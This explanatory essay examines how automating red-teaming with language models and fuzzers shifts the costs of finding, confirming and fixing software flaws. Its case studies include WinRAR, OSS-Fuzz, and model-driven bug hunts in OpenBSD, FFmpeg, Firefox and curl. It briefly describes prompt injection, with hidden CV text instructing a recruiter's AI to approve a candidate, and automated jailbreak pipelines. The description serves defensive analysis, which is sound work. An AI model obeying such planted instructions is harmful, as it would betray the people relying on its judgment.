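# How the costs of attack and defense change as AI red-teaming is automated

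## What attack and defense consist of, and how to count their costs

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The system may be ordinary software, such as a browser or a company's payroll server, or it may be an AI model. For a long time, red-teaming was done by scarce specialists. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do much of this work. They read code for flaws, write programs that exploit those flaws, and draft repairs. Criminals and spies can use the same models for the same steps, so making red-teaming cheaper also makes attacks cheaper. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on which parts of the work get cheaper and who has to do those parts.

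### One flaw in a file archiver

WinRAR is a Windows program that packs and unpacks file archives. Until July 2025 it had a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. A specially built archive could make WinRAR write files into folders the user had not chosen. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something. In this case it was an archive that looked like a job applicant's CV, and unpacking it also installed a hidden program on the user's computer. ESET, the security company that noticed the attack, reports in *Update WinRAR tools now* (2025) that a Russia-aligned group called RomCom emailed these fake CVs to companies in Europe and Canada.

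ESET's researchers spotted the archive on July 18 and told WinRAR's developer on July 24. Until then the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because the people who could fix it do not yet know about it. The developer had a fix in a test version the same day and released the finished version on July 30. From then on the flaw was an n-day, meaning that it was publicly known and had a fix but was still present on every computer whose owner had not installed the new version.

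The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation. It was long for WinRAR because the central update systems that organizations use for their other programs don't cover WinRAR, so somebody has to update it by hand. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals and nation-state groups are exploiting a six-month old WinRAR defect* reports that six months after the fix, Google's analysts had traced attacks through the same flaw to at least three criminal groups, four Russian state groups and one group based in China. Trend Micro's *Old WinRAR Flaw Fuels Attacks on Ukraine* (2026) found attackers still making new exploit files in April 2026.

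RomCom's work does not differ technically from a red team's. If the developer had hired testers who found the same flaw and built a similar archive to prove it, that would have been red-teaming, and the testers would have attached the archive to a bug report.

### What changes when the target is an AI model

NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers often target the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or a filter on inputs and outputs. The counterpart of the exploit is then a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual automated set-up, in which an attack model writes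 inputs, the target model answers them, and a judge model decides whether the attack worked.

So far this is much like software testing, but the repair is different. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares two superficially similar flaws. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this permanently by sending commands and user data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in text that a language model will read. In David C's example, also a CV, hidden text tells a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. It predicts the next piece of text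 from everything before it, so developers can make the attack less likely to work, or limit the damage, but probably cannot rule it out.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, generalize the point: small code changes often fix software flaws, while many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. They also cite exceptions in conventional systems, such as Spectre, a family of processor flaws that engineers can only contain, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. They add that attackers do not care which kind of flaw they use, since a chatbot or an AI agent is a model wrapped in a lot of conventional software and they can attack whichever part is weakest. The difference still matters for counting costs, because money spent on repairing software usually closes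 a particular hole, while money spent on hardening a model mostly lowers the chance that the next attack succeeds. Once a developer has released a model for download, the developer can no longer fix the copies.

### Fixed costs, marginal costs and cost curves

A producer pays a fixed cost once, regardless of how much it produces. The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Software is the standard example of high fixed and low marginal costs, because the first copy may cost millions and the next almost nothing. The same is true of exploits, which are also software. Someone had to find the WinRAR flaw and work out how to use it, but targeting each additional victim took only one more email. CyberScoop reports that ready-made tools for building archives that exploit the flaw were public, so later attackers avoided even the fixed cost.

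A fix has the same cost structure up to a point. The WinRAR developer wrote it once, within a day, and copying it costs nothing. But installing it takes someone's attention on each computer, or at least in each organization, and that marginal cost kept the flaw useful to attackers.

A cost curve relates what a side spends to what it gets, such as the number of vulnerabilities found or the chance that an attack succeeds. Automation can lower the whole curve, or it can make the first few results cheap while later ones stay as expensive as before. The average cost per vulnerability doesn't show which of these has happened.

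### The stages, and which of them an attacker can skip

CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, divides the handling of a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. For counting costs, it helps to treat proof of a flaw's impact as a separate stage and to fold reporting and public awareness into the stages around them. A candidate report is a tool's unconfirmed output pointing to a possible vulnerability. It becomes a validated finding once someone confirms that the vulnerability is real.

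| Stage | What the defender does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Produces candidate reports | The same, or a flaw that others have published |
| Confirm | Checks every candidate, removes duplicates | One candidate that works |
| Prove impact | Shows what the flaw allows, if its priority depends on that | A reliable exploit |
| Prepare a fix | Writes and tests a change to the code | Nothing |
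| Review and release | Approves the change, ships a new version, informs users | Nothing |
| Install | Updates every affected system | Nothing |

The last three stages make up remediation, which is all the work from a validated finding to an installed fix. Attackers skip it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, points out in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) that attackers also save work at the second stage, because they have no burden of quality control. If a tool produces nine false alarms and one working exploit, the attacker throws away the nine. A defender has to investigate all ten and then make sure the repair doesn't break something else. Attackers who work with n-days can also skip the search, because they can locate the flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix.

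Attackers tend to have more work to do than defenders at one stage, working out how a flaw can be exploited. A defender who sees that a program mishandles memory can often correct it without learning how a skilled intruder might have used the error. The attacker has to learn this, and then needs an exploit that works reliably on other people's computers without setting off alarms.

Installing fixes gets the least attention in accounts of AI and security, although the rest of the defender's spending is wasted without it. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, about flaws found by an AI model, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the technology favors defenders, provided that defenders can write the fixes and get them to users quickly.

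### One way in against all of them

An old argument holds that attackers have the easier job because they need only one way in, while defenders must close all of them. Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates this with a calculation. It supposes that a large product contains a million bugs and that a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, the attacker, has 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, has ten million hours, ten thousand times as many, and finds about 10,000 bugs. But Brian is safe only if Paddy's bug is among them, and the chance of that is about ten million in a billion, or 1%. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but these figures don't follow from its inputs. The corrected ones strengthen its argument.)

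Anderson also considered how defenders might overcome this disadvantage. It helps Brian little if only one bug in a hundred affects security, because Paddy then needs a hundred helpers, whose combined effort is still far less than Brian's. Two other possibilities are more promising. A single change might remove many bugs at once. For example, if half of them are the same kind of memory error, a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, might eliminate that half. Or the designers could shrink the security-critical part of the system until testers can search all of it. Anderson doubted that vendors would shrink it soon, since this makes work harder for the developers they need to attract.

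Only someone who can change the system can use either of those escapes, which is the usual qualification to the old argument. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls the defender's control over which systems exist and what code they run a crucial asymmetry, but one whose benefits come slowly, because most of the code in use has already been written. A program's maintainers also have its source code, its test suites and the authority to ship a new version. They can test openly for as long as they like, whereas an outsider who probes a live system without permission is usually breaking the law.

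The phrase "one way in" is also misleading, because an intrusion is usually a series of steps and any of them can fail. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine advantages for each side, including that an attacker needs only a single success and that defenders can make the attacker get through all their defenses. Both are real. The programmer Alex Gaynor goes further in *The worst truism in information security* (2018) and argues that the old saying about attackers needing to succeed only once can be reversed. Where defenders watch their systems well, one mistake by the intruder reveals the intrusion, so the attacker has to be perfect. On Gaynor's account, defenders can win without flawless software if finding and using a flaw undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth.

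Browser makers have worked on that basis for years. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) admits that the industry long regarded eliminating exploits as unrealistic and tried instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Such a defense weakens when flaws become cheaper to find, which is unsettling even for vendors who did everything right.

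### An accounting model

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a simple way of keeping the costs apart. They write the total cost of a defensive campaign as a sum of five terms:

$$C_{total} = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T$$

Here $C_G$ is the cost of generating candidate reports, $C_V$ of validating them, $C_I$ of establishing impact, $C_R$ of preparing a fix with its tests and explanation, and $C_T$ of prioritizing, disclosing, reviewing and shipping it. The sum excludes the cost of installing the fix, which other people mostly pay.

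For the cost of a single validated finding, only the first two terms count:

$$C_{finding} = \frac{C_G + C_V}{N_c \cdot \pi_s}$$

$N_c$ is the number of candidate reports and $\pi_s$ is the share of them that are real. Somebody has to check every candidate, but only the real ones appear in the denominator, so the cost per real flaw includes the cost of checking false alarms.

In an invented example, a company spends $5,000 running a model over its code and gets 100 candidate reports. Checking each report costs $150 of an engineer's time, or $15,000 in all, and 20 prove to be real. The company has spent $20,000 on 20 validated findings, or $1,000 each. The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

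| Invented case | Model use | Checking | Real flaws | Cost per validated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5,000 | $15,000 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Model use ten times cheaper | $500 | $15,000 | 20 | $775 |
| Model use free | $0 | $15,000 | 20 | $750 |
| Checking at half the cost | $5,000 | $7,500 | 20 | $625 |
| Twice the share of real flaws | $5,000 | $15,000 | 40 | $500 |
| Model ten times cheaper, half the share real | $500 | $15,000 | 10 | $1,550 |

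Making the model ten times cheaper cuts the cost of a finding by less than a quarter, and even with a free model a finding costs $750. The total depends mostly on the stage that stays expensive. As the last row shows, a tool advertised as cheaper can cost more overall than the one it replaces if it raises more false alarms.

The invented figures are plausible. In one 2026 collaboration on Firefox, 22 of 112 submitted reports described real vulnerabilities, close to the one in five assumed here. Pesoli and colleagues roughly estimate that checking a report costs $50 to $500, assuming it takes half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. They offer this as a sensitivity check because nobody has published the hours actually spent.

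The same numbers give a dollar estimate of the old asymmetry between attack and defense. An attacker with the same tool and checking costs can stop at the first real flaw, which takes about five candidates at $200 each, or $1,000. The company that wants to find all 20 flaws spends $20,000. These totals exclude the company's cost of fixing the flaws and the attacker's cost of developing an exploit.

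The formula gives only an average cost. If a second $5,000 of model use turns up mostly flaws that the first had already found, the next new one will cost far more than $1,000. The formula also measures what a finding costs to produce, which may be very different from what someone will pay for it. Pesoli and colleagues treat the market price as dependent on the buyer's use for the finding, its scarcity, whether the sale is exclusive, the legal risk and the available substitutes. Substitutes matter a good deal to attackers, who have no reason to pay for an exploit if a stolen password gives access to the same system for less.

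Checking can also get faster. How long it takes depends largely on the evidence that comes with a candidate flaw. An engineer may need an afternoon to refute a plausible paragraph about a suspected flaw, while confirming an input that crashes the program every time takes minutes.

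## Fuzzing: what an earlier wave of automation did to the cost of finding flaws

Fuzzing automates the search for software flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in the early 1990s, Miller and colleagues ran 88 programs on random strings of characters and crashed more than 24% of them. The leading fuzzers are now free, so attackers and defenders can use the same ones. Researchers have also measured what it costs to find flaws with them, which makes fuzzing a useful precedent for AI red-teaming.

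### How a fuzzer works its way into a program

Purely random input rarely gets far. A PDF reader, for example, rejects a file that doesn't begin with the right characters, and the code behind that check never runs. Coverage-guided fuzzers get past such checks by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, describe how this works in AFL, one of the most widely used fuzzers:

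1. AFL picks a seed, which is an existing input such as a small valid image file.
2. It mutates the seed many times, by flipping bits, changing numbers or splicing in part of another seed.
3. It runs the program on each mutated input. Markers that AFL added when the program was compiled record which jumps the program makes between blocks of code.
4. If an input reaches new code, AFL adds it to the seeds. If an input crashes the program, AFL saves it for a person to look at.
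5. AFL picks another seed and starts again.

A fuzzer needs far fewer attempts to find a flaw if it keeps the inputs that reach new code. Suppose a program goes wrong only when its input starts with four particular bytes, and that it checks them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average. When a coverage-guided fuzzer gets one byte right, the program passes that check and runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and works on the next byte, and it finds all four in a few thousand attempts.

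Many memory errors do no visible damage when they happen, so testers usually build the program with a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. An input that stops the program every time is good evidence of a real error, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the false-positive rate of Google's fuzzing service near zero. In the accounting model above, this nearly eliminates the cost of checking whether an error exists, although someone still has to judge whether it matters for security. But a fuzzer misses flaws that don't cause a crash or trip a sanitizer, such as one that makes a web shop show one customer another customer's orders.

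### What people still supply

A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, but a software library expects something more specific, such as function calls in a certain order. The small program that connects them is called a harness, and the fuzzer can only test code that the harness lets it reach. Writing a good harness takes considerable knowledge of the target. Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, note that people still write and maintain most harnesses by hand, despite many attempts to automate the work. Google pays rewards for harnesses that cover at least half of a project's code.

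Building a harness is mostly a fixed cost, and harnesses last surprisingly well. Görz and colleagues followed 342 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that fuzzes open-source software every day. Average coverage, the share of the code the fuzzer reaches, fell only slightly over several years. But about 5% of fuzz targets, the individual entry points in a harness, lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and such losses are easy to miss. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, accidentally cut their fuzzing coverage drastically and didn't notice until a security review in 2024.

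GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a worse case. GStreamer, which handles media files on many Linux desktops, had received free machine time from OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. Its two active fuzz targets covered about 19% of its code, so the fuzzing did little to test the rest. OpenSSL, a heavily studied encryption library, had 139 targets.

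Language models now do some of this work. According to SC Media, harnesses written by Google's models added 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects and led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities. One had been in OpenSSL for two decades, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. But a faulty harness can itself cause crashes, so the team behind FuzzingBrain, an automated system, makes every generated harness pass four checks before trusting its crashes. These include checking that the harness has no bugs and calls the library's functions in the expected order, according to FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*.

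### The cost of the same flaws and the cost of new ones

Once a harness exists, a defender can buy more machine time. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured what the extra time achieves. They ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. Of these programs, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz, 25 came from a Google benchmark in which each program contains at least one known vulnerability, and the last six included the video library FFmpeg and the network analyzer Wireshark.

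They found two regularities, which they call empirical laws:

- Finding the same flaws in half the time takes twice as many machines. With 512 times the machines, the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities in the benchmark fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute.
- Finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Each additional flaw multiplies the number of machines by roughly the same factor, for example two.

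Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by recording when each discovery happened in an ordinary run and dividing the times by 512, as if the fuzzer had generated inputs 512 times as fast. This assumes that machines share every useful input instantly and waste no effort on coordination, so real fuzzing would take more machines or more time to make the same discoveries.

The law about new flaws fits the benchmark well, with a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explaining more than 97% of the variation in vulnerabilities found. But the benchmark contains few vulnerabilities, and most of the other data are about crashes or code coverage. In some programs the returns were even worse than the law predicts. For example, AFL covered no more of Wireshark on 64 machines than on eight. By contrast, progress on libxml2, a library for reading structured text files, sped up unexpectedly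 partway through.

### Why each new flaw costs more

Böhme and Falk compare fuzzing to collecting baseball cards. The first packs contain mostly new cards and later ones mostly duplicates. Completing the collection is even harder if some cards are much rarer than others, because the collector keeps drawing the common ones.

In the same way, a fuzzer keeps hitting code and flaws it has already found. If a flaw turns up with probability $p_i$ on each input, the chance that $n$ random inputs all miss it is $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of flaws found, out of $S$ in total, is therefore

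$$S(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right]$$

For an invented example, suppose the most common flaw in a program takes one machine-hour to find on average, the next two hours, the next four, and so on. The formula then gives these results:

| Machine-hours spent | Expected flaws found | Average hours per flaw | Hours for the most recent flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 8 |
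| 64 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 11.3 | 90 | 512 |

Each doubling of machine time uncovers one more flaw. After 1,024 machine-hours, the flaws found have taken an average of 90 hours each, but the most recent took 512 and the next will take 1,024. Rediscovering flaws still takes little time, since eight machines can find the first four or so in an hour.

The example works because the flaws differ so much in rarity. Böhme and Falk point out that the law fails if all flaws are equally hard to find. They infer from the shape of their curves that real flaws roughly follow a power law, with a few very common flaws and many very rare ones.

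This weakens Anderson's calculation about Paddy the attacker and Brian the defender, in which every bug is equally rare. If rarity varies as in the table, Brian's much larger search removes the bugs Paddy would find first, and Brian will already have found almost every bug Paddy finds.

### An attacker who outspends Google

In a thought experiment by Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding new flaws with 25,000 machines, so it runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million for a month, finds five more critical flaws and fixes them. They say an attacker with 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical flaw in a month, and an attacker with 250 million would find five or fewer.

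The figure for 250 million machines fits their law, but the 15% does not. Going from 25,000 to 2.5 million machines takes about 6.6 doublings, so finding five flaws over that range works out to about 0.75 per doubling. Fifteen percent is one divided by 6.6, which is one doubling's share of the five flaws, so they seem to have forgotten to multiply by five. If the discoveries are independent, an expected 0.75 flaws means about a 53% chance of finding at least one.

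Even this is too favorable to Google, because it treats the attacker as continuing Google's search. An attacker who starts separately draws different random inputs, so the total number of flaws found depends on the two sides' combined effort. If Google has tried $n$ inputs and the attacker tries $m$, the formula above gives $S(n+m) - S(n)$ as the expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds. Assuming the same 0.75 flaws per doubling continue, the thought experiment gives the following results.

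| Attacker's machines | Compared with Google's 2.5 million | Expected new flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 250,000 | 10% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2.5 million | equal | 0.75 | 53% |
| 5 million | double | 1.2 | 70% |
| 250 million | 100 times | 5.0 | 99% |

Fuzzing first therefore protects a defender well against attackers with far fewer machines, but poorly against attackers with as many. Very few attackers could run as many machines as Google, but neither could most software owners. An owner who has spent a weekend fuzzing on one server can't expect much protection from it.

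The protection also depends on fixing the flaws. An attacker with the same fuzzer will probably soon find any flaw that a defender has found but not fixed, because known flaws take little effort to find again.

### Attackers with a different tool

All of this assumes that both sides use the same fuzzer, but different fuzzers find different things. *EnFuzz* (2018) tested six fuzzers on 24 programs from the Google benchmark. LibFuzzer explored more paths through the code than AFL on 15 of the programs and fewer on the other nine. A combination of four fuzzers that shared their discoveries explored 42% more paths than AFL alone with the same computing resources. It also found 60 new bugs in projects that others had already fuzzed thoroughly.

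Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* shows what a change of set-up can do. Many people had already fuzzed and audited these two related image-processing programs, and one experienced tester thought the easy finds were gone. Gaynor and Paul Kehrer added the programs to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and February 2018. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours and eventually found more than 425. The first issues appeared too soon for machine time to explain them, so it is more likely that the new harnesses and fuzzers reached code that earlier testers had missed.

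A flaw that is very rare for one tool can be common for another, so a new tool makes flaws cheap to find again. This is how a language model could find a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world. Whoever gets the new tool first benefits, whether attacker or defender, but the benefit may not last. Hamelin, in *Preprint survey*, argues that smarter fuzzers only move the cost barrier, because once they have found the flaws within their reach, the next one becomes exponentially expensive again.

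Zhou and colleagues raise a different objection. Their system, UniFuzz, coordinates AFL across up to 128 processor cores. They compared it with AFL running on a single core for the same total number of core-hours, so 128 cores for one hour count the same as one core for 128 hours. UniFuzz explored 9% more paths on average at 4 core-hours and 28% more at 128, although coordination overhead would be expected to make it do slightly worse. They suggest this faster-than-linear gain might threaten the validity of Böhme and Falk's law.

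It probably doesn't. Zhou and colleagues trace the gain to a quirk of AFL, which tries more mutations of a seed that has just led to a new path. When several cores find the same path at once, all of their seeds get these extra mutations, so promising seeds are mutated more overall. That makes UniFuzz a somewhat better fuzzer than AFL, but its returns still diminish. With 32 times the computing resources, it found only 1.3 to 4.6 times as many paths, depending on the program. The data do show that the law is approximate. On freetype, a library for displaying fonts, each doubling of resources added more new paths than the previous doubling, while on re2, a text-search library, the last doubling added almost none.

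### What Google's free service has found

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. Five months later, Google reported that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. An outside researcher had independently found at least one of them. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. Kato and colleagues count 1,320 projects in August 2025.

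Fuzzing finds bugs in a project much less often after the early sessions. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, most of them daily, in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects. This fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th, then settled around a median of 2.19%. At that rate, a project with daily sessions would have a bug found on about eight days a year.

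Böhme and Falk's law predicts the steep fall but not the long plateau after it. The program stayed the same in their experiments, but projects in OSS-Fuzz keep changing, and new code brings new flaws. Kato and colleagues found that in 15 projects, developers introduced a vulnerability on 2.28% of the days studied. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of the others. So a defender has to keep fuzzing to stay ahead. In a simulation by Kato and colleagues, detecting one more vulnerability took about 92 extra sessions when a model chose which days to fuzz more, and 172 when a simple rule did.

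Estimates of how quickly the service catches new flaws depend on the starting date used. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) gives a median of 5 days for regressions, which are bugs that appear when a change breaks something that used to work. Keller and Meyers (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, traced bugs back to the commits, or code changes, that contributed to them and found a median of 324 days from introduction to fix. The median time from detection to fix was 2 days. For a typical bug, nearly all of the exposure therefore came before detection, when an attacker with a better harness could have found it first.

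### Did fuzzing favor defenders?

Carlini and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, compare language models to fuzzers. When fuzzers were first used at scale, people worried that attackers would find vulnerabilities faster. The researchers agree that attackers did, but point out that fuzzers are now a critical part of defense, citing OSS-Fuzz as an example. They expect language models to help defenders more than attackers too, after a transition that may be "tumultuous".

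The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes only from defenders. OSS-Fuzz publishes the flaws it finds, while attackers keep theirs secret, and Carlini and colleagues do not estimate how many vulnerabilities attackers have found by fuzzing. No one can observe how secure open-source software would be without fuzzers, either. It is easier to check whether defenders had the advantages they need under the cost laws.

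OSS-Fuzz largely favored defenders. Böhme and Falk report that Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines, more than most attackers could afford. The service keeps a bug report private until a fix exists or 90 days have passed, which gives maintainers a head start. Shirai and colleagues collected 72,660 reports, of which 77% were marked as fixed.

Most of these advantages came from Google's money and the maintainers' work, and software without that support lacked them. For *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) collected 5,467 programs from Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and ran two fuzzers on the collection, each for three days, on a single 30-core machine. They found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs, using less than one core-hour per bug. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, the campaign would cost about $220. Many of these bugs may be useless to an attacker, and sorting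 them would cost far more than finding them. But an attacker could have run the same campaign for the same price, so the tools gave defenders no advantage where nobody had fuzzed the software first.

OSS-Fuzz itself had a similar gap. GitHub describes a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, a library for an old document format. Ubuntu's standard document viewer used this library by default, on millions of computers, and an attacker could take over a computer if its user opened one malicious file. OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed the viewer's main PDF library for years, with respectable coverage of about 60%, but its build didn't include DjVuLibre.

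Free infrastructure thus explains much of the defenders' gain, at least in open-source software. A company like Google has its own reasons to fuzz its products, and Böhme and Falk credit its fuzzers with about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser alone. Volunteer maintainers lacked the machines and often the expertise, and they still have to write the fixes. Google began to automate the fixes too in July 2026, when OSS-Fuzz started attaching AI-written patches to some of its reports. Searching with language models may be harder to provide for free. Kilian and Ingram write that continuously scanning large codebases with the most capable models is too expensive for most projects to do themselves.

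## What it costs a language model to find a flaw

A language model reads the program it tests, which a fuzzer never does, and it can also run the program to check its guesses. Carlini and colleagues used both abilities to look for zero-days with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. They published enough detail for a rough estimate of what a discovery cost.

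### The working loop

Their set-up was simple:

1. The model ranks every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses data from the internet gets a 5.
2. The researchers start many copies of the model, each in a sealed-off environment with the program and its source code. Each copy gets a different file to focus on and a short prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
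3. The copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It can add debugging code and try again as often as it likes.
4. It finishes by answering that it found nothing, or by writing a report with an input that demonstrates the flaw.
5. Another copy reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to matter. Human specialists then check the most severe ones before a maintainer hears of them.

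The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg shows why reading code helps to find flaws. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and stores the slice number of each block of pixels as a 16-bit number. The largest 16-bit number, 65,535, means "no slice yet". If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice gets that same number. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of the slice and writes outside its memory. A fuzzer is very unlikely to build such a frame by chance, and code coverage doesn't guide it towards one, because FFmpeg runs the same code for the thousandth slice as for the tenth. A model can find the mismatch by reading the code and then build a frame that triggers it.

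A model's search for flaws still depends on tools from fuzzing. A sanitizer, for example, can confirm a memory error that the model suspects. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that early experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, raised too many false alarms to be practical. Results improved once models could write and run their own test cases, and Mozilla built its system for this on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. For flaws that a sanitizer can't confirm, such as a missing permission check, somebody has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

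### Fifty dollars or twenty thousand

Carlini and colleagues ran their set-up about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of less than $20,000. The most serious of several dozen findings was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The attacker triggers it with a number that the code treats as both below one value and above another, which is possible only because a subtraction overflows.

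The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. This is a misleading price for the flaw, as Carlini and colleagues point out themselves, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If each run costs $c$ on average and finds a particular flaw with probability $p$, the expected cost of finding it is

$$E = \frac{c}{p}$$

Here $c$ is at most $20, so if one run in 1,000 finds the flaw, the expected cost is at most $20,000. The $50 figure leaves out $p$. One success in 1,000 runs is also weak evidence about $p$. If every run had the same chance of success, anything from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000 would be statistically compatible with that result. At $20 a run, the expected cost could then be anywhere between $3,600 and $790,000.

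A buyer who would accept any of the findings can divide the total cost by the number of findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per finding. If some findings are duplicates or trivial, each useful one costs more. The estimate also excludes the wages of the people who built the set-up and checked the reports.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and uncovered several important vulnerabilities. The 16-year-old one was not among the most dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Its age is therefore better evidence of how well it was hidden than of what an attacker would pay for it.

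### Two campaigns on Firefox

Anthropic's first search of Firefox, in early 2026, used an older, publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high-severity.

Carlini and colleagues write that Mozilla confirmed all 112 reports as real bugs, so the other 90 were presumably ordinary bugs with no effect on security. They still count against the tool in the accounting model, because someone had to read them and decide that they didn't matter, but they may be worth fixing anyway. Because crashes are quick to confirm, checking all 112 reports probably cost closer to $5,600 than to $56,000, the ends of the range Pesoli and colleagues estimate.

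Mozilla then built its own pipeline and ran Mythos Preview in it. This uncovered 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Of these, 180 were high-severity, 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

| How the bug came to light | Security bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
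| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

The older methods alone found at least as many bugs as Mozilla used to fix in a month, so the models supplemented them rather than replacing them.

The second campaign found about 13 times as many high-severity bugs as the first. That ratio doesn't measure how much better the new model is, because Mozilla had also improved the pipeline and may have spent much more on running it. Mozilla's account doesn't include the cost of the search.

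A high-severity bug doesn't amount to a usable attack either. Mozilla assigns the rating from the symptoms of a crash, without building an exploit, and an attacker usually needs several such bugs to get through the browser's layers of protection. Some of those layers also made the search harder. Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by tampering with shared templates for JavaScript objects. Mozilla responded by freezing the templates. Its logs show that the models tried this route many times and failed, so the change wasted a good deal of their effort.

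### A disappointing scan of curl

curl, the file-transfer tool whose fuzzing coverage once collapsed unnoticed, gave a very different result. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got direct access to Mythos Preview, but someone who had access scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent a report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what was left after the project's security team had spent some hours on them: one low-severity vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives, which described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned.

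The scan found no memory errors, so a sanitizer could not have confirmed any of the five findings. This probably explains why three false positives got through, while the Firefox reports had none.

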